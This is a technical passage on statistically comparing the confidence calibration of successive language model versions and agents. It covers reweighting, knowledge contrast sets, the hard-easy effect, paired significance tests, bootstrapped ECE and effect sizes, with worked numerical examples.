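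The two methods make opposite assumptions about how a version's confidence would change if it succeeded less often. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* states that its method requires the distribution of confidence among successes, and likewise among failures, to stay comparable as accuracy changes. A version that always reported 0.8 would have to keep reporting 0.8 on harder tasks. This fits a model that doesn't recognise difficulty, whereas rescaling the odds fits one that recognises it fully. Real models lie somewhere in between, and reweighting the results of a single test can't show where.

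The larger Qwen model's reversal on TriviaQA is therefore hard to interpret. Its raw and reweighted Brier scores imply that its confidence in its wrong answers was equivalent to reporting about 0.80 on each, compared with at most 0.73 for the smaller model. This could be worse overconfidence, but a model that is right on 72% of questions has reason to be more confident, even on the questions it misses. After the same reweighting, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 30 points if it always reported 0.717, and zero if it perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. The 7-point reversal is well within that range, so the reweighting alone could explain it.

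The paper recommends the distribution-aligned view as the default and the instance-aligned view as a check, and treats a conclusion as stable when the two agree. The two views agreed in 79% of cases on whether the ECE ranking reversed. Both select on outcomes, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. An evaluator who reweights should report the result with and without rescaled odds. If the newer version is better calibrated both ways, the conclusion holds under either assumption.

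### Tasks on which the outcome changed

The instance-aligned view leaves out the tasks that only one version solves, 30 of the 100 in the example. These tasks show most directly whether confidence follows ability, because a newer version's confidence should have risen on tasks it has learned to solve and fallen on tasks it can no longer solve.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from such cases. The test uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another incorrectly form a knowledge contrast set. The aim is persistent calibration, which means that a method for estimating confidence stays accurate as the model's knowledge changes, without readjustment.

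Ordinary tests can't establish whether a newer version is better calibrated or only more often right, because successive checkpoints know mostly the same things. A confidence that reflects only how hard a question is will therefore do well for each of them. Wang and colleagues showed this by attaching an early checkpoint's confidences, unchanged, to the answers of later ones. On TriviaQA these confidences still had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, although they contained no information about the later checkpoints. On the contrast sets their AUROC was 0.5, the same as chance, because using the same confidence for a success and a failure can't distinguish between them.

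A contrast set also selects on outcomes, so confidence needs a correction here too. Wang and colleagues give the example of two checkpoints that each have an independent 80% chance of answering every question correctly and always report 0.8. On questions where exactly one of them is right, each is right half the time, and a correct 0.8 looks 30 points too high. They therefore replace the two confidences p₁ and p₂ with

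p₁(1 − p₂)/Z and p₂(1 − p₁)/Z, where Z = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

The formula gives the probability that each checkpoint is the correct one, given that exactly one of them is. Two confidences of 0.8 become 0.5 each. If the older checkpoint reports 0.6 and the newer one 0.9, they become 0.14 and 0.86. The formula treats the two outcomes as independent, which isn't strictly true, since the later checkpoint inherits most of its knowledge from the earlier one. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters less when the answers differ, and they got similar results when they fitted the correction to the data instead.

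They tested three open models, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Marin 8B. One result for Marin 8B, on about 5,000 questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, shows what a full test can miss. It compares two sources of confidence. One is self-consistency, which here means the total probability the model gives its answer and equivalent wordings. The other is an "oracle", a small add-on that states confidence and was trained on data from the same checkpoints the test covers.

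| Marin 8B on Jeopardy | Self-consistency | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all questions | 0.886 | 0.890 |
| Brier score, all questions | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| AUROC, contrast sets | 0.760 | 0.825 |
| Brier score, contrast sets | 0.202 | 0.175 |

The two are practically equal across all questions, but the oracle is clearly better on the contrast sets. Most of the paper's comparisons use AUROC, so they measure discrimination, although the paper calls it calibration.

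Even the 0.760 is only slightly above the 0.735 scored by a rule that always gives the later checkpoint the higher confidence, whatever the question. That rule scores well because the later checkpoint is usually the correct one. When Wang and colleagues gave gains and losses of knowledge equal weight, the rule scored 0, self-consistency 0.33 and the oracle 0.46, on a scale where 1 means that the correct answer always has the higher confidence.

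A confidence method trained on earlier checkpoints can also become outdated. On the same questions, an add-on trained only on Marin's first three checkpoints had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129 on the last three, compared with 0.027 for the oracle. For the smaller Olmo model, the difference was slight (0.038 compared with 0.020). An operator who fits a correction to one version's confidence can't assume it will work for the next version.

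Wang and colleagues studied checkpoints from a single training run on short factual questions, so their numbers may not apply to released versions or to agents. The method still works for both, since it needs only each version's confidence and outcome on the same tasks. The test must be fairly large, because few outcomes change between versions. For example, accuracy on Jeopardy rose from 80.4% to 85.9% between two of Marin's later checkpoints. The later checkpoint correctly answered 440 questions that the earlier one had missed, and missed 164 that the earlier one had answered correctly, so the contrast set held 604 of the 4,998 questions.

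Chance also makes agents harder to compare. If both versions solve a task half the time, the old one may fail a single run and the new one succeed, even though ability hasn't changed and confidence should stay the same. Running each version several times on every task, and keeping only the tasks where the success rates clearly differ, removes most of these accidental changes.

### Hard tests, easy tests and a fixed benchmark

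Reweighting has to assume how much confidence changes with difficulty, but this can be measured. Michael and colleagues measured it in a preregistered study. Across all their question sets, the 11 models reported an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, but the overconfidence was concentrated in the harder tests. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science questions and school reading tests, which were easy for them, all the models except the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, were underconfident.

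Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation, which Michael and colleagues favour, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Confidence therefore changes less than accuracy when a task's difficulty changes, so overconfidence grows as the task gets harder, and confidence ends up too low as it gets easier.

The comparison between question sets was made after the fact, and the sets differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, a test on guessing ages at death that varies the difficulty but not the kind of question. They define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the best possible score on it, which they get from the same life tables used for scoring.

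They then measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success. A slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes, so nearly all of the lost accuracy becomes overconfidence. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others, ranging from 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3. On this task, the assumption behind ACE's reweighting is close to the truth for a model like Claude Haiku 3, while rescaling the odds is closer for one like DeepSeek-R1.

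The hard-easy effect complicates any comparison on a fixed test, because the test becomes easier for each version that improves. Take a line of models whose confidence always rises half as fast as accuracy:

mean confidence = 0.45 + 0.5 × accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy on the fixed test | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Second | 70% | 0.80 | +0.10 |
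| Third | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fourth | 98% | 0.94 | −0.04 |

All four versions follow the same rule, even though on this test the overconfidence seems to disappear by the third version and become slight underconfidence in the fourth. If the third version were given harder tasks and solved half of them, its confidence gap would be +0.20, the same as the first version's.

A more direct check than selecting or reweighting outcomes is to add harder tasks of the same kind until the newer version succeeds about as often as the older one did on the original set, then compare their calibration at that accuracy. In software work, for example, the harder tasks could be changes that affect more files. If the newer version is still better calibrated, its confidence reporting has probably improved. The evaluator should avoid tasks that are harder because their instructions are misleading, since these may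 produce overconfidence for a different reason. The evaluator should also choose the harder set using separate trial runs, because picking the tasks that the newer version failed would again select on outcomes.

LifeEval comes close to controlling for accuracy by design, because the life tables limit the best possible average score to 56.8%. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, so differences in accuracy explain little of the difference in their calibration. Two of these models are successive releases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 54.5% and 54.0%. The newer model was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.063 against 0.040, and its mean confidence of 49.8% was about 4 points too low. Its overconfidence also grew faster with difficulty, with a slope of 0.33 against 0.18. Michael and colleagues did not test whether these differences exceed chance, and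 guessing ages at death is far from an agent's usual work.

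## Which statistical tests suit the comparison?

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that a certain difference does not exist. The test then computes the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Two versions can differ in how confident they are, their overall score, the size of their calibration error, or how often they are correct at a given confidence. Each of these differences has its own null hypothesis, so the evaluator has to decide which difference to examine before choosing a test.

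*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that tests comparing two models' calibration are much less common than tests of a single model, because it is hard to work out how a calibration measure behaves under the null hypothesis. The table lists the main options.

| Question | Test | Data needed | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the versions report different confidence? | t-test, Mann-Whitney, two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Confidence | The distributions of confidence differ; calibration may be the same |
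| Does one accept more often? | McNemar (same tasks), two-proportion test (different tasks) | Decisions to accept or decline | The acceptance rates differ |
| Does one have a better overall score? | Paired test on squared error | Confidence and outcome on the same tasks | The Brier scores differ, for any reason |
| Is one version's calibration error larger? | Paired bootstrap of the difference in ECE | Confidence and outcome on the same tasks | The sizes of the errors differ, if bias is under control |
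| Are the versions interchangeable? | Permutation test that swaps version labels | Confidence and outcome on the same tasks | They differ in some way that affects the chosen measure |
| Does a given confidence mean the same success rate? | Logistic regression with an interaction | Confidence and outcome | The calibration curves differ; neither need be better |
| Do their errors differ on some range of tasks? | Cumulative differences with the Kuiper statistic | Confidence and outcome on the same tasks, and a shared order | The errors differ somewhere along that order |
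| Does one separate successes from failures better? | Paired bootstrap of the difference in AUROC | Confidence and outcome on the same tasks | Discrimination differs |
| Is this one version calibrated? | T-Cal, Spiegelhalter's test | Confidence and outcome of one version | That version is miscalibrated |

Every test that uses outcomes needs them for declined tasks too. The formulas below also treat different tasks as independent of each other.

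### Tests that use only confidence or decisions

None of the tests in this group can detect the difference between versions A and B from the earlier example. Both report 0.9 on half of their 1,000 offers and 0.3 on the other half, but A succeeds on 90% of the first half and 30% of the second, while B succeeds on 70% and 50%.

- The t-test compares mean confidence, which is 0.60 for both versions, so t is 0.
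- The Mann-Whitney test asks whether a random confidence from one version tends to be higher than a random confidence from the other. It is the AUROC with version labels in place of outcomes, and here it gives exactly 0.5.
- The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of confidence. The distributions are identical, so the statistic is 0. Collecting 100,000 decisions in the same proportions would leave it at 0.

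These tests can also find a significant difference when calibration has not changed. Version A and its successor are both perfectly calibrated, but Version A reported 0.3 on 50% of offers and its successor did so on 20%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is therefore 0.30, far above the 0.06 needed for significance with 1,000 decisions per version.

The Mann-Whitney and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests also assume two independent samples. Two model versions' confidences on the same tasks are usually correlated, which tends to make these tests miss real changes. A paired t-test or a signed-rank test is a better choice.

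Pairing matters for acceptance rates as well. Suppose two versions face the same 1,000 tasks. Both accept 440 of them, only the older one accepts another 60, and only the newer one accepts another 30. McNemar's test ignores the tasks on which they agree and asks whether the other 90 split evenly:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10, which gives p = 0.002.

A two-proportion test compares 50% with 47% as if the two versions had faced different tasks, and gives p = 0.18. It is the right test only when the tasks did differ. McNemar's test can miss disagreements between versions. If each version accepts 60 tasks that the other declines, the statistic is 0, even though they chose differently on 120 tasks.

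### A paired test on squared error

The Brier score is an average over tasks, which makes it the easiest measure to test. For each task i, the evaluator computes the difference in squared error,

d_i = (c_new,i − Y_new,i)² − (c_old,i − Y_old,i)²,

and divides the mean of these differences by its standard error, s_d/√n, where s_d is their standard deviation. The null hypothesis is that the mean is zero. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recommends a paired t-test or paired bootstrap for any graded score of this kind, and McNemar's test for outcomes that are only right or wrong.

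Treating B as the newer version, the difference is 0.27 − 0.15 = 0.12. The squared errors have a variance of 0.049 for A and 0.088 for B. If the two versions had faced different tasks, the standard error would be

√((0.049 + 0.088)/n),

or 0.012 with 1,000 decisions per version and 0.052 with 50. The difference is about 10 standard errors in the first case and 2.3 in the second (p = 0.02).

When both versions run the same tasks, the standard error depends on how often their outcomes agree. Suppose both report 0.9 on the same 500 tasks, and their outcomes differ on as few tasks as possible. Then A succeeds and B fails on 100 of the tasks at 0.9, B succeeds and A fails on 100 of the tasks at 0.3, and the outcomes agree on the other 800. The difference in squared error is 0.8 on the first 100 tasks, 0.4 on the second 100 and 0 on the rest. Its mean is still 0.12, but the standard error falls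 to 0.008 with 1,000 tasks and 0.036 with 50.

A rejection shows that one version has a lower Brier score, but not that it is better calibrated, since only 0.04 of the 0.12 comes from calibration. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) argues that calibration alone is a very limited basis for comparing models, and favors scores that assess calibration and resolution together, as the Brier score does. A test on the Brier score suits an operator choosing between versions, but a developer who wants to know whether calibration itself changed needs another test.

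The same calculation works for other quantities averaged over tasks. Replacing the squared error with c_i − Y_i tests whether the confidence gaps differ (for A and B, both are 0), and replacing it with each task's earnings tests whether one version makes more money at the operator's threshold.

### A paired bootstrap for the difference in ECE

ECE is not a simple average over tasks, because the absolute values apply to whole bins. The null hypothesis of equal ECE also doesn't specify how the data should look, since two versions can have the same ECE for entirely different reasons. Evaluators therefore usually estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data they already have:

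1. Draw n tasks at random from the n tasks in the test, with replacement, so some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, keep the confidence and outcome of both versions.
3. Compute both ECEs with the same bins and record the difference.
4. Repeat this, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the confidence interval.

If the interval excludes 0, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis. The bootstrap is paired because step 2 keeps both versions' rows together. Drawing tasks separately for each version would ignore that the same tasks are hard for both, and would usually widen the interval.

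Wang and colleagues used this procedure, with 10,000 replicates, to compare methods of estimating confidence across several checkpoints of the same model. They drew the same sequence of questions for every checkpoint because answers to the same question are related, and treating them as independent would overstate the certainty of the results. They also fixed each checkpoint's number of right and wrong answers in every replicate. ECE depends on accuracy, which would vary in a new sample of questions, so fixing these numbers leaves out a source of random variation in ECE. An evaluator comparing two versions should normally let accuracy vary.

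Wang and colleagues calculated each checkpoint's ECE and averaged the results instead of pooling the answers. This is a good approach for comparing several versions because pooling can hide miscalibration. If two checkpoints answer the same questions, always with 60% confidence, and their accuracies are 50% and 70%, their pooled answers look perfectly calibrated even though each checkpoint's confidence is off by 10 points.

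Resampling does not remove the upward bias of ECE. If version A had only 50 decisions, 25 at each confidence, its measured ECE would average about 0.06 by chance alone, even though its true ECE is 0. Each bootstrap replicate would add resampling noise to the noise already in the sample, so the replicates would average about 0.09. Version B's measured ECE is close to its true value of 0.20. The bootstrap interval for the difference, B minus A, would therefore be centred too low, and more replicates would not correct this.

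Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, tested bootstrap intervals for a form of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. In simulations with 100 decisions, intervals that should have contained the true error 90% of the time did so significantly less often when that error was small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, with an estimated error of 4.5%, the bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests clear miscalibration, while the interval from their own method ran from 0 to 8.3%.

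The method starts from a debiased estimate of the squared calibration error and uses the estimate's theoretical distribution instead of resampling. That distribution is different when the true error is zero, so the method has to allow for both cases. The estimate's uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions for a miscalibrated model, and faster for a calibrated one.

The correction matters for small test sets, which are common among language model benchmarks. Sun and colleagues asked four open models for their confidence on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B. With the corrected intervals, only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated.

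These intervals describe one model at a time. Sun and colleagues use them to compare two ways of calibrating the same image classifier, one with an error of 5.2% (90% interval 4.3% to 6.0%) and one with 7.7% (6.8% to 8.4%). The intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence of a difference. Overlap would not have been evidence that the errors were equal, because with equal standard errors and independent samples, two 90% intervals separate only when the difference is significant at about p = 0.02. The check also ignores pairing. A paired bootstrap of the difference between two debiased estimates is a better default, provided the evaluator is cautious about results near zero error.

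### Swapping the version labels

A permutation test simulates the null hypothesis that the two versions are interchangeable. For each task, the evaluator flips a coin and, on heads, swaps the two versions' results, keeping each confidence with its outcome. The evaluator then recomputes the difference in the chosen measure and repeats the whole procedure thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the observed one.

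Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, describe a permutation test for comparing automatic scores of text summaries. They point out that it directly tests whether chance could have produced the difference, whereas a bootstrap does so indirectly, by estimating how much the difference varies. In their simulations, the permutation test also detected real differences more often than the bootstrap.

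Suppose a sample of 50 tasks from the paired example includes five that only A solves, with both versions at 0.9 confidence, and five that only B solves, with both at 0.3. The differences in squared error add up to 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.4 = 6. The test flips a coin for each task to decide whether to swap the version labels, and swapping them on the other 40 tasks doesn't change the total. The shuffled total is 6 only if none of these ten tasks is swapped, and −6 only if all ten are, so the two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

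The test also works for ECE here. Randomly shuffling all 1,000 tasks produces relabelled versions that each succeed on about 80% of tasks at 0.9 confidence and 40% at 0.3. Both have an ECE of about 0.10, so the shuffled differences in ECE lie around 0, far from the observed difference of 0.20.

The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the two versions are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any result. This is a much stronger condition than equal calibration. If two versions have the same calibration error but differ in accuracy or in how they report confidence, they are not exchangeable, and the test can reject the null hypothesis because of those differences.

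Suppose an older version always reports 0.5 and succeeds on half of 1,000 tasks on average. The newer version has the same average success rate but spreads its confidence evenly over 50 values, with 20 tasks at each, and its expected success rate at each value matches its confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated. If each value gets its own bin, the older version's measured ECE is about 0.01 and the newer version's about 0.07, purely because 20 tasks per bin leave more noise than 1,000. Shuffling the version labels gives both groups the same mixture of bins and hence about the same ECE. The observed difference of 0.06 therefore looks far too large for chance, and the test will nearly always reject.

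*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a starker example of unequal bias. With one bin and one data point, a perfect predictor always has a measured error of 0, and a predictor that always reports 1/2 has a measured error of 1/2, though both are calibrated. A debiased estimate reduces this problem. The evaluator should also check that the two versions use a similar number of confidence values before interpreting a rejection of the null hypothesis as a difference in calibration.

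### Does a given confidence mean the same thing?

The most direct null hypothesis about calibration is that both versions have the same calibration curve, so that 0.9 from one means the same success rate as 0.9 from the other. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, trace the classical approach to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 tested a single set of predictions with a logistic regression of outcome on stated probability. It extends naturally to two versions. Let V be 0 for the older version and 1 for the newer, and fit both versions' decisions together:

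logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(c) + d × V + e × V × logit(c).

Here a and b are the older version's intercept and slope, and d and e are the changes in them. The last term is the interaction between version and confidence. If d and e are both 0, the two versions have the same curve.

For A and B, a is 0, b is 1, d is 0.24 and e is −0.72. The standard error of e is 0.07 with 1,000 decisions per version, so the change is about 10 standard errors from zero. With 50 decisions per version, the standard error is 0.33 and p is 0.03.

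When both versions use only a few confidence values, the evaluator can skip the regression and compare the success rates at each value. The success rates of A and B differ by 20 points at both 0.9 (standard error 2.4 points) and 0.3 (standard error 3.0 points). With 50 decisions per version, a combined test gives p = 0.06, slightly weaker evidence than the slope test gives. The slope test gains power by testing for one particular pattern, but it would miss a difference that leaves the slope unchanged.

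The regression has the same weaknesses as the intercept and slope for a single version. If both versions attempted the same tasks, ordinary software also gives the wrong standard errors, because it treats the two rows for each task as independent. The evaluator can cluster the standard errors by task, or refit the regression on bootstrap samples of whole tasks.

Two versions can also have different calibration curves but equally large errors. If both always report 0.8, and the older version succeeds on 70% of tasks and the newer one on 90%, the older version is overconfident and the newer one underconfident by the same amount, so each has an ECE of 0.10. With enough data, a test of equal curves will reject, while a test of equal ECE should not. To find out which version is better calibrated, the evaluator has to compare the sizes of their errors.

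### Cumulative differences

The running total used earlier to measure one version's calibration can also compare two versions. Kloumann, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Cumulative differences between paired samples*, apply it to two populations whose members come in pairs with the same value of some third quantity, such as age. They sort the pairs by that quantity and add up the differences in response from lowest to highest:

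C_k = (1/n) × the sum of (response 1 − response 2) over the first k pairs, with C_0 = 0.

The Kuiper statistic is the range of this total. Under the null hypothesis, the expected difference is zero at every point in the order, so the total varies only by chance. The estimated standard deviation of the total's final value is σ = √(the sum of squared differences)/n.

In the paired example, both versions give each task the same confidence, so the test can order the tasks by confidence and use the outcome as the response. The running total of B's outcomes minus A's, divided by the 1,000 tasks, rises by 100/1,000 = 0.10 over the tasks at 0.3 and falls back to 0 over those at 0.9. The average difference is 0, so a test of accuracy finds no difference, but the Kuiper statistic, which is the range of the running total, is 0.10. The outcomes differ on 200 tasks, so σ is √200/1,000 = 0.014, and chance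 alone would produce a range of about 0.02.

Two real versions rarely give matching confidences on every task, which limits the method. The evaluator then has to order the tasks by something independent of either version, such as the time a person needs for each task, and use the signed error Y − c as the response instead of the outcome. With this change, a rejection can reflect a difference in discrimination rather than calibration. Suppose a new version solves exactly the same tasks as A but always reports 0.60, and both versions are perfectly calibrated. If the evaluator sorts the tasks by A's confidence, the new version's success rate is 30 points below its stated confidence on the first half and 30 points above it on the second, while A has no error on either. The Kuiper statistic is 0.15, and the test rejects because the two versions' errors on hard and easy tasks differ.

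Kloumann and colleagues show how to sort by several quantities at once, using a curve that passes through every combination of their values. In principle, an evaluator could use this method to sort by both versions' confidences. But the result depends somewhat on which quantity comes first, so the evaluator would have to decide that beforehand.

### A paired test of AUROC

The null hypothesis is that both versions separate their successes from their failures equally well. DeLong's test, the standard test for two AUROCs on the same cases, compares two sets of scores against one set of outcomes, as when two doctors rate the same patients. The usual software for the paired test does not apply to two versions of an agent, because one version may succeed at a task that the other fails.

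A paired bootstrap over tasks handles this without changes, because each task is drawn with both of its outcomes. Wang and colleagues also used one for AUROC. Their rule of fixing the number of right and wrong answers does less harm here than for ECE, since AUROC does not depend on the overall success rate.

Version A has an AUROC of 0.81 and version B has 0.60. If the versions had been tested on different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 0.02 with 1,000 decisions per version and 0.09 with 50, so even the smaller test would just detect the difference (p = 0.02). Rejecting the hypothesis that the two AUROCs are equal provides no evidence about calibration.

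### Two separate verdicts are not a comparison

Many well-known tests check whether a single model is calibrated. T-Cal, from Lee and colleagues, computes a debiased calibration error at several bin widths and rejects calibration if any of these errors is too large compared with what a perfectly calibrated model would produce. It assumes finely graded confidences, and Lee and colleagues recommend classical tests when a model uses only a few values. They also prove that no test can reliably detect miscalibration that varies too abruptly along the confidence scale, so passing T-Cal does not prove that a model is calibrated.

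Spiegelhalter's test checks whether the Brier score is higher or lower than a calibrated model's would be. It computes

z = the sum of (Y_i − c_i)(1 − 2c_i) / √(the sum of (1 − 2c_i)² × c_i(1 − c_i)).

With 1,000 decisions, z is 0 for version A and 17.8 for version B. Decisions at a confidence of 0.5 have no weight, so a version that always reports 0.5 can never fail the test, whatever its success rate.

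Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a more general procedure, consistency resampling. They draw confidences from the data and generate artificial outcomes from them, so that a prediction with a confidence of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being correct. The p-value is the share of these artificial datasets whose calibration error is at least as large as that of the real data. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) tests a single model using running totals instead.

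If the older version passes such a test and the newer one fails, that doesn't establish that calibration got worse. Suppose both versions report 0.9 confidence on each of 100 tasks. The older version succeeds on 85, which is 1.67 standard errors below the expected 90 (p = 0.10), and the newer one on 84, which is 2.0 standard errors below (p = 0.046). Only the newer version fails at the 0.05 level, but their success rates differ by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 5 points.

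A version with a larger measured error can even pass while one with a smaller error fails. An older version that reports 0.5 on 50 tasks and succeeds on 62% is off by 12 points but passes (p = 0.09). A newer version that reports 0.5 on 1,000 tasks and succeeds on 54% is off by 4 points but fails (p = 0.01). This can easily happen in logs of deployed agents, where the version that accepts more tasks also produces more outcomes.

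Vaicenavicius and colleagues warn of this case in general and saw something similar in their own experiments. While they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, the test quite consistently flagged the versions with the best predictive score as miscalibrated.

Two model versions can also get the same test result without being equally well calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* points out that a large enough sample will always lead to rejection, because no real dataset matches a theoretical distribution perfectly. Both versions can therefore fail even if one has a much larger calibration error. If both pass, the sample may simply have been too small to detect miscalibration, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* notes that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not establish it. An evaluator who wants to claim that calibration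 stayed the same should report a confidence interval for the difference that excludes any change large enough to matter.

### Many versions, many measures, one primary test

Comparing each pair of four versions on four measures takes 24 tests, because four versions form six pairs. If all the null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%. The tests share data, so the actual chance will be different, but still far above 5%.

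Kotawala lists three standard corrections. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.003, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20.

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Only p-values below 0.0125 count, so one test is significant.
- Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.015 is below 0.0167 but 0.030 is above 0.025, so two tests are significant. Holm gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never rejects less, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.
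- Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest p-value that is below its rank times 0.05/4 and accepts it together with all smaller ones. The third is below 0.0375, so three tests are significant. This limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, not the chance of any false finding at all.

Holm suits a small number of claims that must each be reliable, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search through many tasks or settings for changes to investigate further.

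No correction covers choices an evaluator makes after seeing the results. In Kotawala's example, two open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions. The usual form of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and the exact form gives p = 0.054, so an evaluator who tried both could report whichever result they preferred. Calibration leaves far more room for this, because the evaluator chooses the bins, the bandwidth, how to treat refusals and the measure itself.

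The direction of a test also has to be chosen before seeing the results. Wang and colleagues mark the best result in each column of their tables and then run one-sided tests of whether it beats the others. If two versions were equally good, the one with the higher score would look significantly better at the 5% level about 10% of the time, because either could have scored higher. A two-sided test avoids this for a single pair. Checking the p-value repeatedly as decisions come in, and stopping when it drops below 0.05, also produces too many false positives. Kotawala tried a sequential test that stays valid under repeated checks and found that it roughly doubled the threshold a difference has to pass.

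The evaluator should therefore name one primary test before the runs and treat the others as supporting evidence. For an operator deciding whether to replace a model, a good choice is the paired test on squared error, or on earnings if the threshold and costs are known. To show that calibration itself has changed, the evaluator can test for a difference between the calibration curves, using either the interaction model or the success rates at each common confidence value, and can compare the sizes of the calibration errors with a paired bootstrap of debiased ECE. The written plan should settle every choice in advance, for example: "The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same debiased ECE on these 1,000 tasks, with one bin for each common confidence value. We will test it with a two-sided paired bootstrap of 10,000 replicates at the 5% level, and count each refusal as a declined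 task."

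## How large is the difference, and how many decisions does it take to detect it?

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the number of decisions, so a trivial difference can produce a tiny p-value if there are enough decisions. An effect size measures only the size of the difference. As with the tests, some effect sizes describe calibration and others describe only how confident the versions are.

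### Effect sizes for a shift in confidence

Cohen's d divides a difference in means by the spread of the individual values:

d = (mean confidence of the newer version − mean confidence of the older) / pooled SD.

SD stands for standard deviation. With equal numbers of decisions, the pooled SD is the square root of the average of the two variances. Cliff's delta uses only the order of the values. *Thermal Perceptual Thresholds are typical in Autism Spectrum Disorder* defines it as the probability that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from the other, minus the reverse probability:

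δ = P(c_new > c_old) − P(c_new < c_old).

Versions A and B each report 0.9 confidence on half of their offers and 0.3 on the other half, so Cohen's d and Cliff's δ are both 0. The means are equal, which gives d = 0/0.30 = 0. A random confidence from B exceeds one from A with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and falls below it equally often, so δ = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Yet A's stated confidence matches its success rate, while B's is off by 20 percentage points.

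The two measures can also be large when both versions are perfectly calibrated, as version A and its calibrated successor are. The successor reported 0.9 on 80% of offers and 0.3 on the rest. Compared with A, its d is 0.18/0.27 = 0.66 and its δ is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

### Effect sizes for calibration and for use

The evaluator should report differences in calibration as differences in ECE, Brier score and slope, each in its own units and with a confidence interval. The success rate among accepted tasks and the payoff per offer are natural measures of the difference in use. In the table, B is the newer version, and the two versions' outcomes differ on 200 of the 1,000 tasks they both attempt, the same assumption as in the earlier paired example.

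| Effect size | A | B | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 | from a paired bootstrap |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.27 | +0.12 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.28 | −0.72 | −0.82 to −0.62 |
| Success among accepted tasks, 50% accepted | 90% | 70% | −20 points | −23.5 to −16.5 |
| Payoff per offer, $1 reward and $1 loss | $0.40 | $0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.24 to −$0.16 |

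The interval shows how uncertain the estimated Brier difference is. With 50 tasks instead of 1,000, it would run from 0.05 to 0.19.

Success rates among accepted tasks are comparable only when both versions accept the same share. At a threshold of 0.5, A and its successor both succeed on 90% of the tasks they accept, but A accepts 50% of the offers and the successor 80%. To accept 80%, A would have to add 300 of the offers where its confidence is 0.3, and its success rate would drop to 67.5%. The difference in success rate at an equal share depends only on accuracy and on how well confidence ranks the tasks, so a version that reported every confidence 10 points too high would score the same.

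The payoff per offer does reflect such an error, because each version applies the operator's threshold to its own stated confidence. Each payoff figure applies only to one reward and one loss, so the report has to give both.

### Why "small" and "large" say little

Researchers often label d as small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8. For Cliff's delta, *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* gives cut-offs of 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43, notes that not everyone accepts them, and cites 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as an alternative. Converting the benchmarks for d to Cliff's delta, assuming a normal distribution, gives 0.148, 0.33 and 0.474. The δ of 0.30 between version A and its successor is therefore small by the converted benchmarks and medium by the other two sets of cut-offs.

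The labels also don't reflect what the decisions cost. An evaluator can use Cohen's d to describe calibration by applying it to squared errors. For A and B, d is then 0.12/0.26 = 0.46, just short of medium. It is the same whether a failure costs $1 and B still makes money, or costs $3 and B loses money.

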